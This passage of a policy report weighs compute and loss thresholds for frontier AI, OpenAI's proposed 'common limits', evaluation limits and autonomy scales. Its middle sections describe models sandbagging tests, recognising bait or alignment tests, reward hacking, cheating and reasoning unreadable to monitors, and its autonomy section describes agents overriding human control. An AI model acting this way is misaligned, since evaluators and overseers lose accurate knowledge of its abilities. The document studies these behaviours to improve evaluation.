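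Better algorithms weaken compute thresholds. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to get the same result, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Something like this seems to have happened already. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, and often far less, even though some of them advanced the frontier. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Such a developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the legal limit applies to the training of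 one model.

California's law places its main duties on large companies that have trained at least one model above the limit. A company that has done so once cannot easily escape these duties, but a newcomer with better methods might reach the frontier without the law ever applying to it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a limit of 10²⁵ for large developers. At the hypothetical rate above, better algorithms would cancel out this tenfold reduction in about two years.

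Developers can also get around compute limits through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model may have taken 10²⁶ operations to train, but the new model can acquire much of its ability with a small fraction of that. The stronger model's training operations do not count toward the new model's total unless the rule includes them.

A limit on training does not count the computing power a model uses afterward to reason for longer or make repeated attempts at a task. A model with an 11% chance of completing a task has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and if the user can easily check which attempt worked, that is nearly as good as a much stronger model. Even within training, the same amount of computing power can improve a model more at one stage than at another. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based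 AI policies* suggests that in current frontier models, extra reasoning training probably yields more than extra pretraining, so two models trained with the same total computing power can differ a lot in ability.

Computing power has always been a poor sign that a model has become dangerous, and it is getting worse. The Frontier Model Forum's idea of using it as a first filter still makes sense, provided that legislators keep lowering the computing limit and have some other way to cover strong models that fall below it.

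### OpenAI's curve and the proposal for common limits

Training loss might predict capabilities better than computing power does, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers had usually kept such figures secret because they reveal a lot about a company's progress.

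OpenAI tested the models after pretraining, on a sample of its own source code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the unreleased model. Small differences in these values have accompanied large differences in what models can do. Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's value with fluent conversation, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and a value of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

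Most of the recent fall in loss came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, fits two straight lines to the data and finds that they fit best with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because OpenAI published values for only 13 models; 机器之心 reports METR's range as about four to ten times.

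Loss did not fall steadily in the earlier period either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come after pretraining.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, worried that the acceleration might be an artefact. OpenAI measures loss on code, and developers have been putting more code into their training data, so a model could get better at predicting code without becoming more capable overall. OpenAI also concedes that its test sample is small. Ivanov measured the loss of the downloadable models he studied on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and got similar results with each. That makes an artefact less likely, but it does not rule one out for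 OpenAI's models, which he could not test. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same curve plotted against computing power, which would help show how much of the fall in loss came from using more computing power and how much from better methods.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as judged by a concrete milestone set in advance. One example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. This if-then commitment is unusual because a developer would have to hold back once its model became good enough at predicting text, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous ability in it.

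机器之心 summarises his reasons for choosing loss. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in a single number. It remains informative as models improve, unlike many benchmarks, on which models reach the maximum score. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, during which some of the risks may arise.

However, knowing a model's loss is not enough to predict which capabilities it will have. Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that developers may not be testing for them yet, and he expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognising tests. A loss of 0.69 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about one half (in the geometric average),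 which does not indicate any particular ability. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

There may be little time to find out. If METR's faster trend continued from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 more than two years.

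### Whether developers could share a measure of loss

A common limit on loss requires that a given loss mean the same thing at every company. At present it does not, because loss is an average per token and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 117. If the first company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second's splits it into 170, the models' losses are 0.90 and 0.69. The first model would appear to be about as good as GPT-4, and the second would appear to be in Pachocki's range of transformative capabilities.

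Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected on the day the proposal came out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would restrict Anthropic sooner. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. But part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company acting in good faith to create a fair common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting. It is also unclear whether OpenAI adjusted its own curve, since its tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

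Choosing the test data is harder. OpenAI can hardly give its source code to competitors, and if it did, the code would soon end up in their training data and spoil the test. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily put together a shared dataset. It could use text written after the models finished training, as Ivanov did, but it would have to keep collecting new text of roughly constant difficulty, or the limit would drift.

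A deeper problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that nobody knows how low loss can go. It cannot reach zero, because some of what programmers write, such as the names they choose, is unpredictable. On OpenAI's data, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. A regulator who spaced the limits evenly might therefore allow much larger advances at some points than at others.

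Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are not very concerned about this. They think developers should slow down now anyway, so they see less need to work out the training loss at which a model would become dangerous. That answer is reasonable for people who already agree with them, but it does not help someone who accepts development up to a dangerous point and wants to know where that point is.

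### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praising OpenAI's openness and publishing Anthropic's own curve. The two curves use different scales, so only the changes within each are informative. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. The loss fell to 0.279 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and stayed there for the next two versions. It was 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.225, according to 机器之心, which gives the figures in detail.

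Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
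| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Even among recent models, a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243, while an unreleased model from August scored only 175.8 with a loss of 0.238.

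Ivanov's formula gives a rough estimate of how much progress would slow if developers agreed to stop lowering their loss. At a fixed loss, downloadable models gained 6.9 points a year on the capability index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. A limit on loss would therefore at most halve the pace, though statistical uncertainty puts the remaining share between 35% and 75%. Ivanov doubts that these figures carry over to the leading companies. The slowdown could well be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

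The second drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse than it should. Until now they have wanted to lower it, which is one reason it has been a reliable guide to capabilities. A limit based on loss would give them a reason to raise it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer who trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it can still be extremely capable. A developer could also add a nonsense token and train the model to give it half the probability at every position. That would raise the loss by 0.69, and ignoring the token afterwards would restore the original model.

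Auditors would probably notice tricks like these. Kaplan is more worried about ordinary technical choices, such as how a developer adjusts the final phase of pretraining or whether it trains the model to do something besides predict the next token. Such choices can raise the loss with little or no effect on the finished model, and a developer might make them without thinking of them as cheating. They would also lose the developer almost no revenue, because customers do not pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

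Opinions differ on how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could surely raise a model's loss easily while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate, although he agreed that a developer could trivially sabotage a model's result on a given dataset. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code, inspect the data and train the model briefly to reveal anything the developer had hidden. They expect that auditors would catch the worst abuses and that developers could amend the standard over time. That seems plausible if the auditors have full access, but relying on such auditors removes much of the simplicity that made loss attractive as a limit.

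The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more intense reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can lead to reward hacking. As evidence, he cites automated tests of four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

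Kaplan admits that this evidence is weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. Kaplan concedes that this happens but expects monitors to improve along with the models. The two companies disagree about which part of training deserves more caution, and neither has published enough evidence to settle the question.

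Several of these objections apply less to Pachocki's proposal than to a simpler one that limits only loss. He wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", and he listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. Larsen and colleagues assessed the simpler version and still thought it would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. Apart from the gains after pretraining, their main reservation was that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and could use them all at once if it were lifted.

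Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model: a general capability index, internal tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans are still involved. The index correctly ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, but developers can calculate it only after reinforcement learning, when the model may already be in use inside the company. It is also an average, so a large improvement in one dangerous skill might hardly change it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan would therefore also give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could test unreleased models, and have companies wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research.

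## Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability

Evaluators with full access to an unreleased model still have to decide what counts as having a capability. A model might write a working cyberattack only in response to certain wording, only if it can run its own code, only after some extra training, or only once in 50 attempts. Which of these matter depends on the threat model. A criminal who uses a model through a company's website can reword requests and try again, but usually can't retrain the model. Someone who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can do all three. For a threshold about misuse, a model has a dangerous capability if the people in the threat model could get it to do the dangerous thing often enough to matter, with the tools and patience they are likely to have.

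A model's average success rate doesn't show which tasks it can do reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was near 50%, but someone applying a threshold for a particular attack would need to know whether the model could carry out that attack always, sometimes or never.

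### What a test can rule out

A model that carries out an attack during a test has the ability to do so, provided the testers have checked that it didn't cheat or remember the answer from its training data. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

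A model that can sometimes do a task may still fail every trial by chance. Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a task. If its true success rate were 3%, the probability of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers can rule out success rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. That may not be very reassuring, because an attacker who made 100 attempts with a 3% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

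As a rule of thumb, n failures and no successes rule out success rates above about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 failures on a single task. METR makes only about 1,000 runs when it evaluates a model on its whole collection of tasks, and the process takes at least one or two weeks. It runs each task six times, and a model that failed all six could still have a success rate as high as 39% on that task. METR's overall estimates are more precise than this because they combine results from many tasks. These upper limits also assume that the attacker uses the same prompt and tools as the testers.

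Testers usually have some idea beforehand of how likely a model is to be past a threshold. How much a test result should change that estimate depends on how reliable the test is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of models like the one being tested are past the threshold, and that the test wrongly flags 30% of those below it. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are past the threshold and 800 are below it, and the test clears 560 of the 800. If it catches 90% of the models past the threshold, it misses 20, so 20 of the 580 cleared models, or about 3%, are past the threshold. If it catches only half, it misses 100, and their share of the cleared models rises to about 15%.

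| Chance that the model is past the threshold | Test catches 90% of dangerous models | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After the test clears it | 3% | 15% |
| After the test flags it | 43% | 29% |

A developer might reasonably release a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous but not one with a 15% chance, and the test result would be the same in both cases. Nobody can directly measure what share of dangerous models a test catches, because that would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. In the bottom row, even a flagged model is more likely than not to be below the threshold, so a flag is weak evidence for persuading others to act.

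Barnett and Thiergart consider the lack of an upper bound a fundamental limit that testers cannot remove by working harder. They are right if the aim is certainty, but developers can often make do with less than certainty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a simple method of comparing a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, it is probably no more dangerous. This doesn't help much with the strongest models, which people worry about most.

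Barnett and Thiergart also accept that, in principle, testers could assess the risk of misuse if they were better than attackers at getting a model to do dangerous work. Developers can give testers advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it further. If attackers steal the model, or the developer publishes its weights, the testers lose most of their advantage. Testers may also find it hard to match a national intelligence agency, whose abilities are secret.

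### Elicitation

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, can change a test result enormously. Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime later gave the model a new scaffold, which is software that provides tools and manages the model's work step by step. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The new scaffold would have moved the model from far below a 50% threshold to far above it.

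That case is old and extreme. Developers now train models to use tools and work through long tasks, so the models may depend less on clever scaffolds. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this might happen, but they were very uncertain.

Further training can also bring out abilities that a model barely shows at first. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, describes an experiment on how well four reasoning models could follow instructions about their written reasoning. On average, they followed the instructions 2.9% of the time at first, and 8.8% of the time on a different set of tasks after a small amount of training on similar instructions. That is still low, but it is about three times the rate a tester would have found without the extra training.

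METR's usual procedure shows how much judgement elicitation requires. The evaluators first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger set, so that tuning the scaffold to the practice tasks doesn't inflate the score. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough token budget and whether it gained any points by cheating. People review suspicious runs and may change the scores.

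Testers have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. For misuse, they can aim to do at least as well as plausible attackers. A model that acts on its own is harder to test, because it might be better than any human tester at using its own abilities.

Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the group expects of its employees. A high score may therefore reflect a test that is easier than the real task, just as a low score may reflect poor elicitation.

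### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Better elicitation helps if the model is trying to do well, but a model can also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. It can also score badly because it refuses to answer dangerous questions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers check for both sandbagging and refusals before concluding that a low score means low ability.

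Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, but to deliberately hide an ability during tests and use it elsewhere, it would have to be able to tell tests from other situations.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it looked for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model gave METR more confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. But METR also reported that models were becoming more aware of being evaluated.

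In November 2026, METR published a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. They often noticed that a setting looked fake or that a task was bait.

This is mainly a problem for tests of propensity, since a model that recognises bait can behave well just for the test. It makes results like Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's bait test harder to interpret. METR's finding is weaker evidence about capability tests, because it shows that models recognise tests, not that they deliberately fail them. Still, it is getting harder for testers to argue that a model is too unaware of its situation to fail selectively. The check on GPT-5 also relied on the model's written reasoning,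 and METR's training experiment suggests that models can fairly easily gain more control over that reasoning.

Sandbagging would make a test much less reliable because only models with the dangerous capability would do it. If a quarter of the dangerous models in the invented example above sandbagged successfully, the test would catch 67.5% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and the chance that a cleared model was dangerous would rise from 3% to 10%.

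One proposed remedy for sandbagging is to train the model further on the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of good performance, such as attacks on known software flaws. It would not work for abilities that no human has, such as finding a type of flaw that nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to train on. Testers would therefore find sandbagging hardest to rule out for the most novel abilities.

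### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Developers have had the most experience with inconclusive tests in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR note by Luca Righetti (2026). By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests, which put them in what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", where the risk was neither clearly low nor clearly high.

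The earlier example shows why. Once models get good at answering biology questions, a quick test flags nearly all of them. Suppose it flags 99% of the models that are past the threshold and 90% of those that are not. A flag then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 22%. The test never provided good evidence that a model was dangerous. It was useful while most models did poorly on it, because a poor result was good evidence of safety.

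Better evidence has to come from people attempting something like the dangerous task, with and without a model's help. The long trial that Anthropic supported took place in a wet lab, where people worked with real biological materials. Anthropic did not name the trial, but it was probably the one that the research organisation Active Site published on 18 February 2026, six days before Anthropic wrote of the zone of ambiguity. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in its field.

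For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. People who didn't know which group a participant was in judged the results.

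The AI models made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also finished that task about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

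A trial of this size could easily have missed an important effect. Five people finished without AI, so 13 would have had to finish with it, about two and a half times the rate, for the difference to be statistically significant. The researchers would have needed roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. Yet a model that doubled the number of people who could make a biological weapon might well count as giving "significant help". The result is good evidence against a very large effect from those models but not much evidence about a moderate one.

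The result also depends on how well novices could use the models. The participants had four hours of training in using them and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. In one of the tasks, the models often gave them wrong information. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the participants with models found the models less helpful as the eight weeks went on. The study gives a realistic picture of what beginners could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but experts, or novices with a better model, might have got much more out of it.

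Almost six months passed between the end of the trial and its publication. In that time, developers released Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, among other models. By December 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. A developer that wants to use such a trial to decide whether to release a new model will therefore have to delay the release for months or rely on results for older models.

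Even a clear result would leave people unsure how much risk there is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a finding of fivefold higher success with models, in a future trial of the same design, would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the actual trial's results and one another's forecasts.

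### Why abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure

Evaluators have run into related problems measuring the abilities that would let AI systems do AI research. The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each software task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance at tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the model itself works on them.

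The method needs tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the evaluators can't tell at what task length its success rate would fall to half. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its newly enlarged collection had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but measuring how long they take people is expensive. METR hires skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks. If three of them each spend 40 hours on a task, METR pays for 120 hours of expert work to get one data point, and some of them may not finish. For the longest tasks, METR therefore relies on estimates more often than on measured times.

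The margins of error become very wide when there are few long tasks and it is uncertain how long humans take to complete them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and at that pace, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take about two years. If a threshold had been set at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

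These intervals understate the uncertainty because METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that allowing for errors in those times widened the intervals by 14%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore better established than the level of the horizons, but a threshold applies to the level. At the 2019–2025 pace, a 2.3-fold error would shift the estimated date of crossing a threshold by about eight months.

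Equal increases in time horizon may also not represent equal increases in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who set a threshold by extending the early trend could misjudge how much a model would have to improve to reach it.

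METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

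These tasks resemble a researcher's work more than fixing a bug does, so they are a better guide to whether AI could take over research. They are also slower and more expensive to score, because experts have to read the answers and may disagree about them. The models did not design a useful evaluation with the prompts and tools that METR gave them, but a better scaffold might change that, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

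Evaluators could instead measure how much AI speeds up people's work by timing software developers with and without it. This has also become harder because many developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. The time one task takes therefore no longer shows how much work a developer gets done.

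## Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy can mean at least four things: the length of the tasks a system can finish alone, how often a person has to approve its steps, how much access it has, and whether it sets its own goals. A threshold based on autonomy could apply to very different systems unless it specifies which of these it covers.

Suppose an online shop has a coding agent that can usually finish repairs that would take an engineer three hours. The shop could use it in any of these ways:

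| Arrangement | Human approval | Access | Who chooses the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer checks and installs each repair | Every repair | A copy of the code | Engineer |
| The agent works all night and the engineer checks the results in the morning | Once a day | A copy of the code | Engineer |
| The agent installs each repair once the engineer approves it | Every repair | The live site | Engineer |
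| The agent installs repairs without asking | None | The live site | Engineer |
| The agent looks for things to improve and installs the changes | None | The live site | Agent |

A bad repair usually wastes some of the engineer's time in the first two arrangements, but in the last two it could stop customers from paying or expose their card numbers. A capability test would give the same result in all five, because the model is the same. If the shop switched to a model that could finish ten-hour repairs, the agent would be more capable, but its access and the number of approvals would stay the same until the shop changed them.

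An AI agent's aims can come from the user or from the model. A shop that uses an AI agent can let it choose which work to do, but training can also give a model aims that nobody chose, such as getting a high score by cheating.

### Published scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They name five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on ability, they imagine one agent, with the same tools throughout, handling a request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy:

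| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
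| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat access to tools as part of agency, which they distinguish from autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with many tools might ask permission before every step.

Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning the AI helps only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A law that required safeguards from level 3 upwards would have to specify which scale it was using.

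*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates each system on its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and the range of tasks it can do. Autonomy runs from 0 to 5, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. Efficacy covers how much the system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people.

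| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can only affect a game. The ratings can also change when someone gives a model new tools or uses it in a new setting, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

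Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating distinguishes simulated environments, "mediated" ones (where people carry out what the AI suggests) and physical ones. The shop's agent doesn't fit any of these well once it can install its own repairs, because it changes a live website without human help but touches no physical object. This gap is serious because a cyberattack can do enormous damage through software alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the ratings only as initial guidance, and suggest that speed and reversibility may need to be added.

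*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the top level, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code. The paper argues that risk grows as people cede control, and that the top level is especially dangerous because the agent could override human control. At the lower levels, developers decide which functions exist and can, for example, block communication with outsiders.

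### Whether any scale shows where danger begins

Mitchell and colleagues draw the clearest line, but ordinary coding agents already cross it. The shop's agent writes and runs code even when it works on a copy of the software and an engineer checks everything. Yet *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so it must be using the term differently. Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, in which the code goes "beyond predefined constraints". That would exclude an agent confined to a copy of the shop's software, but whether an agent counts as fully autonomous would then depend on what it can reach and whether its limits hold.

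The argument for drawing the line at the top level of autonomy is based on a review of products, surveys and earlier research, which did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Risk plausibly rises with autonomy, but if it rises steadily, there is no special reason to draw the line at the top. The historical example used to support the argument raises a similar problem. In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks. However, the computers were only issuing a warning, which would put them near the bottom of the scale, and they would still have been dangerous if people had trusted them.

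Some researchers would not rule out full autonomy. Feng and colleagues think careful development of a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed simulation, and that users may sometimes make the results worse by intervening in work too complex for them to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept full autonomy only if the system's effects were wholly contained, its capabilities were significantly limited and it was robustly aligned. In reply to people who hope that very general AI will solve problems such as climate change, Mitchell and colleagues say that humans should still keep some control over it.

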